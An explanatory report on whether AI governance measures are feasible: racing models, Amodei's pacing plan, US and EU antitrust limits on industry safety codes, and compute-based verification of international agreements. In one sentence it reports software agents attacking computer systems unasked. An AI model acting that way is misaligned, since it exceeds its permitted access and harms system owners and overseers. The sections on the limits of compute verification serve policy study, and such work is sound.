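# Testing whether AI governance proposals are feasible: antitrust limits on industry self-regulation and verification of international AI agreements

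## What a feasibility study asks of an AI governance proposal

AI governance is the body of laws, agreements and company rules that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Many proposals concern frontier AI companies, the few companies (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) that develop the most capable general-purpose models. A feasibility study is research into whether a proposed measure could work, not whether it would be desirable. *Political Feasibility*, by the philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, gives a rough definition in which a state of affairs is feasible if people could actually bring it about.

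A proposal can be popular and still seem infeasible. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, called for a ban on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance at virtually all economically relevant work) until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. In the institute's polling, 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Yet according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), most critics of the ban argue that it is infeasible because a state that stopped would fall behind one that continued.

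Feasibility also comes in degrees. Some obstacles, such as the laws of physics, can rule a measure out, while others only lower its chances. For example, a legislature may block a bill this year and pass it after the next election.

### Technical, legal and political feasibility

A proposal is technically feasible if the means to carry it out exist. A cap on the size of AI systems, for example, requires a way to measure their size. Policymakers often don't ask whether such means exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of policies that rely on control of AI hardware, lists each policy's undemonstrated assumptions about the technology.

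A measure is legally feasible if the law permits it, and politically feasible if the companies, legislators or foreign governments whose consent it needs would give it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) divides the subject differently, pairing technical feasibility and legitimacy with economic viability. For an agreement between rivals, cost is mostly a reason to refuse consent, so it fits under political feasibility.

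A coordinated pause in AI development shows how the features that make a proposal effective can also expose it to legal challenge. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the companies would have to commit to the pause, notify one another, check one another's compliance and punish any company that broke the agreement. But those features would also help a plaintiff prove in court that competitors had agreed to hold back their products. Letting each company decide alone whether to pause would remove nearly all of the legal risk, but also most of the pause's effect.

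Congress could remove the conflict with antitrust law by ordering companies to stop at specified danger levels, since obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term, so this version of the proposal is legally sound but not politically feasible for now.

### The racing problem

Companies that want to be careful need an agreement because a company that slows down alone mostly hands the lead to someone else. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to suspend their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the request, but no laboratory paused. Felstead's explanation is that none could be confident the others would follow.

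Game theorists often describe this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, although both would do better if both held back. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the idea to states. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) In its model, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by ψ, the strength of the rivalry. If a state slows down alone, its own capability grows more slowly while its rival's keeps growing at full speed, so its security falls. Both states therefore cut safety work to the lowest level they can bear.

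The numbers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) give a feel for the trap. In each round of this game a player chooses safe or unsafe development:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You play safe | you earn 1 | you earn 0.6 |
| You play unsafe | you earn 2.4 | you earn 2 |

Playing unsafe earns more points in each round, whatever the other player does. Two unsafe players even earn more per round than two safe ones, so the dilemma comes only from the risk of disaster, which builds up over the whole race. Two players who always play safe can each expect 59 points in total, while two who always play unsafe can each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Once the chance of disaster passes about 13%, both would do better by always playing safe, even though the unsafe move still earns more in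 every round.

Not everyone accepts that the real race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is always in a state's interest. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to race. A treaty would need extremely reliable checks in a prisoner's dilemma, because each party cheats whenever it can, but in a trust dilemma the checks only have to give each side enough confidence to begin cooperating.

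Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose whether to pause AI development or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The states' choices depend on how bad they think a loss of control over AI would be. If they expect little harm compared with the benefit of winning, both race. If they expect enough harm, each pauses whatever the other does, and a treaty would add little. An agreement is most useful in the range between these, which the paper calls "Trust", where each state would pause if its rival did, but not alone. In another, more difficult case, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived risk is rising and that a moratorium is therefore becoming more plausible, but they rely heavily on open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what governments would do.

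The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) build a similar model for companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from zero to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below full speed. When the leading firm's capabilities run ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels, either can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

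The comparison behind this is simple when the firms are level and the risk is constant. Racing makes both firms' profits grow faster than moving at the speed of safety research does, and restraint leaves both better off when the yearly risk of disaster exceeds that extra growth. Suppose racing would raise profits by 10% a year and restraint by 4%. Then restraint is better for both firms once the risk exceeds 6% a year. (These figures are only an illustration.)

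Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Their model shows what profit-seeking firms would do under its assumptions. It can't show how large the real risk is, or how large executives believe it to be.

Agreements are appealing because they can bind competitors. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) points out that companies under a rule want their rivals under it too. Countries may refuse to restrain their own companies unless they can see rival countries doing the same. Leading companies may also support agreements out of self-interest, since a limit on everyone's progress could protect their lead.

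### Amodei's three-step plan

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a plan in September 2026 that involves agreements among companies and agreements among states. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without halting development. He gives two reasons. AI systems have begun to speed up the building of their successors, and a group of OpenAI's software agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The plan has three steps:

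1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, continuing access like that of an employee. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), that includes offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Coordination among companies in democracies. Frontier AI companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
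3. Coordination with authoritarian governments. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with states such as China. Amodei thinks a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most achievable. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still.

A company can admit evaluators without anyone else's consent, but coordination among companies raises antitrust issues. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Within days, consumers had sued Anthropic and three other companies over an alleged agreement to slow down (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Coordination with authoritarian governments depends on verification, because neither side will take the other's word. Amodei calls embedded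 evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, but a foreign government may see little reason to trust an evaluator whom an American company invited in.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a complete stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Its stated reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. These are mainly reasons why a pause would be undesirable, so the claim that it is infeasible needs separate evidence.

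### The basics of antitrust law

Antitrust law, as competition law is called in the US, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Its central provision, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff under section 1 has to prove an agreement, so a company that slows down purely on its own judgement does not violate that section.

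Courts are most suspicious of horizontal agreements, which are made between competitors at the same level of a market, such as two carmakers that agree to divide up customers. A carmaker's contract with a dealer is not horizontal. A pact between Anthropic and OpenAI on how fast to develop models would be.

Courts then apply one of two tests. Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal regardless of their effects or purpose. Price-fixing is the standard example, and courts usually treat agreements to limit output the same way. Under the rule of reason, which covers most other agreements between competitors, the court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

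Whether a pause is legal depends largely on which test a court applies. A pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could treat it as a limit on output. In that case the companies' reasons would not count. Under the rule of reason, the companies could give their reasons, but they would need to show a benefit to competition, and Felstead doubts that judges would accept safety as one.

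A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect treble damages, which are three times the loss the agreement caused. State attorneys general can also sue, even when federal officials have decided not to. A cautious company lawyer may therefore advise against an agreement that would probably survive in court, because the defence would take years. Congress can pass a statute, called an antitrust exemption, that removes specified conduct from antitrust law. Amodei asked for a narrow "waiver" for certain conversations about safety.

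### The basics of verification

Verification is how one party to an agreement gains confidence that another is complying. The party being checked is the prover, and the party checking is the verifier. In a treaty between the United States and China, each country would play both roles. The prover has secrets to protect, including military ones, so a good verification scheme reveals whether the prover is complying and as little else as possible.

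Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start from compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which large developers keep by the thousand in data centres. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second can perform about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ in a day, so 10,000 such chips can perform at most about 8.6 × 10²⁵ in 100 days. A verifier who knows the number of chips, their speed and the time available can therefore calculate the maximum size of a training run without seeing the developer's code.

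Training is the process of building a model by adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data. Inference is the later use of the model to answer questions or carry out tasks. The same chips can often do both, so counting chips does not show which they are being used for. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), existing rules on compute cover training thoroughly but barely cover inference. That gap matters for any agreement about how developers use a model after training it.

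Chips are easier to watch than software for physical reasons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, meaning that an outsider can find it, a supplier can withhold it and an inspector can count it. A trained model is a set of files that someone can secretly copy and carry out of a building. A large data centre is hard to hide from national technical means, the satellites and intelligence that one state uses to monitor another without its cooperation. *The Manhattan Trap* relies on this point, but only for as long as the most advanced AI needs enormous data centres.

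Inspectors who find the chips must still determine what they are computing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains that an inspector standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Chips training a forbidden model may look just like chips running a weather forecast. Some recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing, which can help an owner prove facts about a computation without revealing the data. The technique is ready only for less sensitive work and at limited scale.

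Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where the political barriers are severe. They also note that states' willingness to sign an agreement can depend on whether they can check compliance, so a technical advance may ease political barriers.

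### Kinds of feasibility study

Researchers have used very different methods to study company agreements and international verification. A 1970s court ruling and a test on an AI chip can both be evidence about feasibility, but they support different kinds of conclusions.

| Kind of study | What researchers do | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-law analysis | Apply past rulings to a new kind of agreement | Which legal test a court would probably use | How a judge will rule on facts no court has seen |
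| Comparative law | Set the rules of different jurisdictions, or different legal tools, side by side | Which lawful routes exist, and on what conditions | Whether officials elsewhere would open the same route |
| Observed events | Follow what companies, courts and officials do after a real proposal | How people respond when money and power are at stake | Whether a second attempt would go the same way |
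| Expert review | Ask specialists to assess or rate methods | Where informed opinion agrees, and which gaps worry it | Whether a method works in practice |
| Quantitative estimate | Calculate, for instance, how much compute a state could hide | The rough scale of a problem, and which assumptions drive it | Anything firmer than those assumptions |
| Technical experiment | Build a method and test it on chips or models | Whether it works under the tested conditions | Whether it would defeat a determined state |
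| Historical comparison | Examine earlier treaties, such as those on nuclear and chemical weapons | What kinds of inspection states have accepted before | Whether AI is similar enough for the precedent to hold |

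## Reading US case law: may rivals agree not to build unsafe AI?

Lawyers judge an untested agreement by comparing it with agreements that courts have already ruled on. O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, applied this method to a promise among AI engineers not to build unsafe AI. The main question was whether a court would use the per se rule or the rule of reason.

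The default answer is discouraging. Courts usually condemn competitors who jointly refuse to make a product, without asking why they refused. But the Supreme Court has sometimes been gentler with rules that professionals such as dentists and engineers make for themselves. O'Keefe draws from those rulings three conditions for rule-of-reason review:

- A professional body issues the rule.
- The rule does not directly affect prices or the level of output.
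- The rule tries to correct a market failure, such as clients knowing far less than the professionals they hire.

O'Keefe thinks a professional code against building unsafe AI could plausibly meet all three, but claims only a "colorable argument" for applying the gentler test, the rule of reason. Lawyers call an argument colorable when it is plausible enough to deserve a hearing. O'Keefe does not argue that the code would pass that test or be legal. The code is also a promise among engineers, whereas Amodei's plan involves an agreement among companies.

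### The exception for professions

The exception began in a footnote to *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975). The Supreme Court held that a minimum fee schedule for lawyers was illegal price-fixing and rejected the argument that antitrust law did not cover professions. In the footnote, the Court added that the "public service aspect" of a profession might sometimes require different treatment, but it did not say when.

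Later rulings made the exception a little clearer. In 1982 the Court applied the per se rule to doctors who had agreed on maximum fees. According to the Federalist Society's *Increasing The FTC'S Burden*, the Court has since used the rule of reason for some professional conduct other than price-fixing. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Court wrote that it had been "slow to condemn" professional associations' rules as illegal per se, and that the per se rule against boycotts mostly covers powerful firms that pressure suppliers or customers to avoid a competitor. Engineers who only decline to build something are not applying that kind of pressure.

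O'Keefe finds *Wilk v. American Medical Association* the most helpful precedent. The association's code told doctors to practise scientific medicine and not to associate professionally with anyone who did otherwise, which the association took to include chiropractors. In 1983, a federal appeals court held that the per se rule did not apply because the association's concern for patients raised questions of enough "delicacy and novelty". But after a second trial under a more lenient test, a judge found in 1987 that the association's boycott of chiropractors had violated the Sherman Act, and the appeals court upheld that ruling in 1990.

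O'Keefe also points to engineers' codes of ethics. The National Society of Professional Engineers tells its members to put public safety first. Its ethics board has advised that it would be unethical for an engineer to remove emergency exit lights from a design to save money, or for another to write software that understates a power plant's pollution. O'Keefe knew of only one antitrust challenge to an engineering code and inferred that a similar code for AI would be fairly safe from challenge. This is weak evidence, because people rarely lose a valuable business when an engineer insists on exit lights, while the owner of a frontier model blocked under an AI code could lose billions of dollars and would have a strong reason to sue.

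### Why safety alone is no defence

The engineers lost the one challenge that O'Keefe knew of. In 1964 the National Society of Professional Engineers adopted a rule that stopped its members from competing on price. They could not give a customer a price to compare with other engineers' prices until the customer had chosen an engineer, and they had to withdraw if the customer insisted. The government sued in 1972. The society answered that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, inferior work that would endanger the public.

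In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. The trial court had made no finding on the danger, and the Supreme Court agreed that none was needed. Under the rule of reason, a judge asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. The judge does not ask whether competition itself is good for the public, because Congress settled that question when it passed the Sherman Act.

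The U.S. Supreme Court called the society's argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It said an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute", because cars, drugs, aircraft parts and countless other products can cause serious harm if badly made.

O'Keefe notes that the engineers' argument closely resembles the racing argument for AI agreements. Even if several AI companies could prove that racing was likely to cause a catastrophe, a judge following this ruling would tell them to take their proof to Congress. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers can make their claims checkable, also found that courts have consistently rejected defences based on safety.

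The ruling leaves some room for safety rules. The society could ask the trial court to permit a narrower guideline against deceptively low bids. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court also acknowledged that courts had upheld some safety-related limits on how a product is marketed. Those limits had no anticompetitive effect and were a reasonable part of a seller's effort to protect the public, or to protect itself from lawsuits.

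An ancillary restraint is a restriction that supports a larger legitimate purpose. The limits of this doctrine are still unsettled, so the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) recommended that federal agencies clarify it.

Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, wanted to leave more room for ethical rules that may reduce competition but are important to a profession. One example was a medical association's standards of minimum competence, which may reduce the number of new doctors. Standards for AI engineers could have a similar effect. However, Blackmun's opinion was a concurrence, which does not bind later courts.

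### Better information as a benefit to competition

Anyone defending a safety code therefore has to show that it makes competition work better. The most promising argument is that buyers often can't tell a safe AI system from an unsafe one, so a careful developer may be unable to charge more for its care, and a careless one can undercut it. The economist George Akerlof described in 1970 how dishonest sellers tend to drive out honest ones when buyers can't recognise quality. A rule that kept the worst products off the market might give buyers enough trust to buy more, and leave developers to compete on things buyers can judge.

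The best support for this argument is *California Dental Ass'n v Federal Trade Comm'n*, a 1999 U.S. Supreme Court decision. A dentists' association restricted advertisements that promised discounts or made claims about quality. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an antitrust enforcement agency, ruled against the association. An appeals court agreed after a "quick look", a shortened version of the rule of reason for agreements whose harm to competition is obvious.

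The U.S. Supreme Court (1999) held, by five votes to four, that the appeals court had examined the dentists' limits on advertising too quickly. Patients find it hard to judge a dentist's work, so limits on misleading advertisements might help competition, harm it or make no difference. The Court did not decide which, but it required more evidence of harm before the dentists had to prove a benefit.

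Courts have kept using this approach. Syfert's *California Dental Ass'n v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* lists decisions that cite the case, including some from 2025. But the victory was limited. According to the Federalist Society's *narrow victory for dentists in supreme court has limited significance*, courts can still condemn some agreements under the rule of reason without proof that the parties had market power, the ability to raise prices or exclude competitors.

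O'Keefe argues that AI engineers, like dentists, know much more than their clients about the quality of their work. But the rule must benefit those clients. If someone uses an AI model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers. An economist would call the danger to them a market failure too, but O'Keefe accepts that it would not count here. That excludes many of the risks that people want AI safety agreements to address.

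The comparison with the California dentists has another weakness. A code against unsafe AI would restrict the product itself, whereas the dentists restricted advertising and could still offer every kind of treatment. The Court said the output that mattered was presumably dental services, not advertisements.

In this respect the code looks more like the agreement in *Indiana Federation of Dentists*. Insurers had asked dentists for x-rays to check whether expensive treatment was necessary, and a group of dentists agreed not to send them. The U.S. Supreme Court readily condemned the agreement under the rule of reason, because the dentists were withholding a service their customers wanted and could show no benefit to competition. The dentists argued that insurers would misjudge the x-rays and refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. The Court treated this as a claim that informed customers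 would choose badly, which it had already rejected in the engineers' case. It added that even if the x-rays were useless, the dentists had no right to decide that for their customers.

Much therefore depends on what an AI company's customers know. *California Dental* supports the engineers who refuse to build an unsafe model if customers don't realise it is unsafe, but *Indiana Federation of Dentists* supports the plaintiff if customers know and want the model anyway.

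### Professional bodies and the meaning of output

O'Keefe suggests that AI engineers could adopt the code through a new or existing professional organisation. Engineering is a recognised profession, but AI engineers do not generally need a licence. In 1978 about 325,000 of the 750,000 graduate engineers in the United States were registered, usually after four years of practice and a written examination. A new society whose members all worked for four or five AI companies would look more like a meeting of those companies than a profession. A group's name doesn't help much either. The Indiana dentists called their group a "union", hoping to avoid antitrust law, but had dropped that argument by the time their case reached the Supreme Court.

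A code that binds only individual engineers may also be ineffective, because a company whose staff refused to release a model could hire people outside the society. If companies agreed not to do this, they would be making the kind of agreement that the code was meant to avoid.

O'Keefe adds that the engineers arguably have no financial interest in the agreement, which would make a court less likely to find harm to competition. But an engineer who owns shares in a leading AI company may gain from a rule that holds back smaller rivals. Judges also consider what participants wrote at the time. In *Indiana Federation of Dentists*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted an organiser who had told colleagues that they were "fighting an economic war".

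The condition about output depends on a footnote in O'Keefe's paper that defines "level of output" as a level above zero. A cartel that sells fewer cars can charge more for each one, but engineers who refuse to make any unsafe models have none to sell at a higher price. Although the distinction makes sense, O'Keefe supports it with a textbook, not a ruling. A plaintiff could reply that removing one model from the market lets other developers charge more for theirs.

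### Safety standards used against rivals

Product standards give companies another way to have an agreement judged under the rule of reason, without having to claim to be a profession. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court recognised that a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products. Even so, most lower courts had applied the rule of reason to private associations' standards, because good standards can help competition. The Court was referring to safety standards based on objective expert judgement, with procedures that stop members from using them to exclude competitors.

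*Allied Tube* shows what can happen without those procedures. A private fire-safety association published an electrical code that many state and local governments adopted as law. The code allowed builders to run electrical wires through steel tubing, and in 1980 a manufacturer asked the association to approve plastic tubing as well. There was a scientific basis for concern, since the plastic might give off toxic fumes in a fire, but the steel companies did not rely on it. They recruited 230 people to join the association, paid more than $100,000 in expenses, and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

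The jury found that the largest steel company had acted, at least in part, on a genuine belief that plastic tubing was unsafe. It still found the company liable and awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, which the law triples to $11.4 million. The Supreme Court rejected the company's claim to be immune from the suit but did not review the finding that it had broken antitrust law. For AI companies, this means that a sincere concern about safety does not excuse a biased procedure. If the leading developers met to choose a safety test that their own models passed and a new competitor's failed, the competitor could cite this case in a suit against them.

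Enforcing an industry standard adds to the antitrust risk. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had refused its heater a seal of approval, using arbitrary tests influenced by the manufacturer's competitors. It also alleged that gas companies refused to supply gas for heaters without the seal, so nobody had a reason to buy one. The Court held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the Sherman Act. The manufacturer did not need to show that the public had lost a better product.

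The equivalent in AI would be cloud companies agreeing not to rent chips to any developer that ignored a safety code. According to a footnote in *Allied Tube*, courts scrutinize joint efforts to enforce a private standard more strictly than agreement on the standard alone. A code with no penalties is therefore safer in court, but developers lose nothing by ignoring it.

### Working through the rule of reason: a failed safety test

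Suppose a society of AI engineers adopts a rule about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. An independent laboratory tests each agent on 1,000 tasks, and no member may help deploy an agent that breaks a user's prohibition in more than ten of them. One company's agent fails in 30 tasks, its engineers refuse to release it, and the company sues the society.

The judge first has to choose a test. The society would argue that it is a professional body, that the rule sets no prices, and that customers care about disobedient agents but can't easily detect them. The plaintiff would answer that competitors' employees have agreed to keep a product off the market. Suppose the judge accepts the society's argument and applies the full rule of reason. Courts usually proceed in three steps, with the burden of proof passing from one side to the other:

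1. The plaintiff must prove harm to competition. It can define the market and show that the society's members have power in it, or it can show actual effects. In Indiana, for example, insurers had been unable to obtain x-rays for years in the towns where the dentists' group was strong. The plaintiff here might show that customers had ordered its agent and that competitors raised their prices when it failed to appear. If customers had twenty similar agents to choose from, this would be difficult.
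2. The society must then prove a benefit to competition. It could not succeed merely by showing that the rule prevented accidents. It might succeed by showing that businesses had avoided AI agents because they couldn't tell which ones were reliable, and had started to buy them after the rule took effect.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive rule would achieve the same benefit. The obvious alternative is to publish every agent's score and let customers decide.

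If the plaintiff can't show a good alternative, the court weighs the harm against the benefit. The society is most vulnerable at the third step, because it has defended its rule as a source of information, and published scores would supply that information without a ban. The society might reply that customers wouldn't understand the scores, but that sounds like the Indiana dentists' claim that insurers would misuse x-rays. A better reply is that a few unreliable agents would destroy trust in all of them, so that even careful developers would lose sales, but the society would need evidence for this. A rule that required only publication would be much easier to defend.

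If the laboratory instead tested whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the ban might prevent far greater harm, but it would be harder to defend because most of the people it protected would not be customers. The society could argue that businesses don't want to buy from a developer whose model might cause a disaster, but that benefit to customers is small compared with the rule's real purpose.

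### Replacing the test with a cap on training size

Now suppose the society drops the test and forbids its members to train any model with more than 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One company has 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and another has 20,000. In 100 days the larger company could use up to about 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the smaller one about 1.7 × 10²⁶. Under the cap, the larger company could use less than a quarter of that compute on any one model, and most of its advantage would disappear. If larger training runs produce better models, the cap would deny customers a better model even if it was perfectly safe.

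The cap is more likely to face the per se rule because it sets a level above zero, so O'Keefe's distinction between reducing a product's output and refusing to make it no longer helps. The society could argue that FLOP measure an input and that each company may still sell its models to as many customers as it likes. This argument is reasonable but may fail. In *Indiana Federation of Dentists*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a refusal to compete on the package of services offered to customers harms the market no less than a refusal to compete on price. A judge could say the same about a refusal to compete on model capability.

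Even under the rule of reason, the society would struggle to prove a benefit to competition. A customer can learn little about a model's safety from the size of its training run, and a developer can publish that size without limiting it. The remaining justification is that competition to build larger models is dangerous, but that argument failed in the engineers' case. The plaintiff could also argue that the safety test is a less restrictive alternative, since it would block only models that failed it.

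Under these precedents, companies could plausibly defend the common safety standards that Amodei wants them to adopt, especially if the standards mainly inform customers. Limits on the rate of progress resemble the cap, and companies that want them would face much less antitrust risk with an exemption from Congress.

### What only a trial can settle

Legal analysis can show which arguments a judge would have to answer, but not how a court will find the facts. In *Indiana Federation of Dentists v. Federal Trade Commission* (1984), an appeals court applied the rule of reason and concluded that the evidence did not show harm to competition. Two years later the Supreme Court unanimously reached the opposite conclusion from the same record, so a lawyer in 1985 could have described the legal test correctly and still given the dentists bad advice.

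In *California Dental*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that the effect of restricting discount advertisements had to be shown by evidence, not theory. It sent the case back to the appeals court, which found in 2000 that the FTC had not proved its claims. The dentists thus won under the rule of reason, the same standard under which the American Medical Association had lost.

A trial over an AI safety code would raise factual questions that a court cannot answer from earlier cases: whether the safety test predicts how a model behaves outside the laboratory, whether customers understand the results and would have bought the model that failed, and whether the people who wrote the code expected it to hurt a particular competitor. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, the consumers' lawsuit over the alleged slowdown agreement, a court could examine evidence on some of these questions, but only if the case gets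 far enough.

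## Comparing forms of cooperation by legal risk

Besides adopting a safety code, AI companies could agree to share accident reports, test one another's models or limit the size of the models they train. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) compared fourteen forms of cooperation under European Union competition law. For each, they explained its purpose, looked for possible breaches and suggested changes that would make a breach less likely. They gave their conclusions in words rather than scores, and studied only legal feasibility, not whether companies would want to cooperate.

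EU law can apply even to an agreement between two American companies, because it covers conduct anywhere that affects trade in the EU. The European Commission, which enforces it, can order companies to end an agreement and fine them up to 10% of their worldwide annual turnover. The Commission often learns of agreements from competitors. As Hua and Belfield point out, a developer that has fallen behind might complain about the leaders, and might have useful evidence if it attended their early discussions.

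### Article 101 of the EU treaty

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the counterpart of section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition by "object or effect". An agreement restricts competition by object if it is so harmful by nature that the Commission need not prove its effects. Examples are price-fixing, limits on output and payments to a competitor to delay a product. For other agreements, the Commission must show a likely effect on the market.

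An informal understanding can count as an agreement, and an agreement can be illegal as soon as companies reach it, even if they never act on it. Public statements may also count. The Commission took the preliminary view that container shipping companies had broken the law by announcing future price increases, although they had not contacted one another directly. An AI company that publicly offers to slow down if its rivals do the same therefore takes more legal risk than one that simply slows down.

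Article 101(3) makes an exception for agreements that meet four conditions:

1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Each restriction is indispensable for achieving the benefit.
4. The agreement does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

The companies have to prove that they meet all four conditions. They also have to judge for themselves whether they meet them, because the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

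Hua and Belfield compare the EU exception to the American rule of reason, but the exception is more open to arguments about safety. In 1994 the European Commission accepted a joint venture between two glassmakers partly because their new car glass would make driving safer. In the American engineers' case, the court rejected safety as a defence. In theory, an agreement that restricts competition by object can also qualify for the EU exception, though it rarely does. The American per se rule allows no such defence.

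Companies would need evidence that their agreement makes AI safer, which is difficult to provide because antitrust lawyers usually assume that competition gives consumers better products, including safer ones. The EU's chief antitrust enforcer has taken a similar view of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

The fourth condition is a particular problem for a slowdown. A slowdown that every leading developer joins may end the race, but it also eliminates competition. If several developers stay out, the agreement is more likely to be lawful but less likely to end the race.

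The American exception for professions has a European parallel. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's highest court held that a Dutch bar association's rule fell outside Article 101(1) because it was reasonably necessary for the proper practice of law. But the rule had a public-law character, which a private society of AI engineers could not easily claim for its own rules.

### The fourteen verdicts

| Form of cooperation | Hua and Belfield's verdict |
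|---|---|
| Bounties (rewards for reporting bias or safety faults) | Generally low risk |
| Windfall Clause (a promise to give away part of any enormous profits) | Low risk, even if rivals agree to sign it together |
| Audits by an independent third party | Low risk if the auditor keeps each company's secrets and will audit any developer |
| Standard safety benchmarks | Low risk if voluntary and open to all |
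| Standard audit trails (logs of how developers built and ran a system) | Low risk on the same conditions as benchmarks |
| Secure enclaves (protected areas of a chip) | Usually lawful between AI and chip companies; between AI companies, the rules on standards apply |
| Incident sharing | No risk if public; manageable if private |
| Red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | Manageable if companies exchange little information |
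| Staff secondments to a competitor | Lawful in theory, but secrets may leak in practice |
| Mutual monitoring | Risky, because a third party could usually do it instead |
| Compute accounting (reporting the compute behind a project) | Risky between competitors, because compute is a major cost |
| Advance notice of research or products | Riskier than other exchanges of information, because rivals may agree on a delay |
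| Publication and release norms | Advice is usually lawful; a ban may restrict competition by object |
| Assist Clause (a promise to stop competing with a leading project and help it) | May break the law both when companies agree to it and when they carry it out |

Of these forms of cooperation, the Assist Clause is the closest to a slowdown. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Hua and Belfield considered several ways for the trailing company to keep such a promise, including slowing its research, moving staff to safety work and dismissing staff. Each option is lawful if the company makes the decision independently. If it has an understanding with the leading company, moving staff to safety work is easier to defend than dismissing them, because the safety work may directly benefit consumers.

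Two companies also take less legal risk if they start cooperating early, when neither is close to a finished product. But the charter's typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. The clause would thus take effect at about the time when antitrust law treats ending competition as most harmful.

The study has important limitations because it relies on 2011 guidelines that the Commission replaced in 2023 and does not assess a joint limit on training. It also appeared a few months before the Commission's first decision against companies for limiting technical progress.

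### Do benefits to the public count?

O'Keefe accepted that safety benefits to people who are not customers would not count under American law. The sustainability chapter of the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors allows slightly more scope for counting such benefits.

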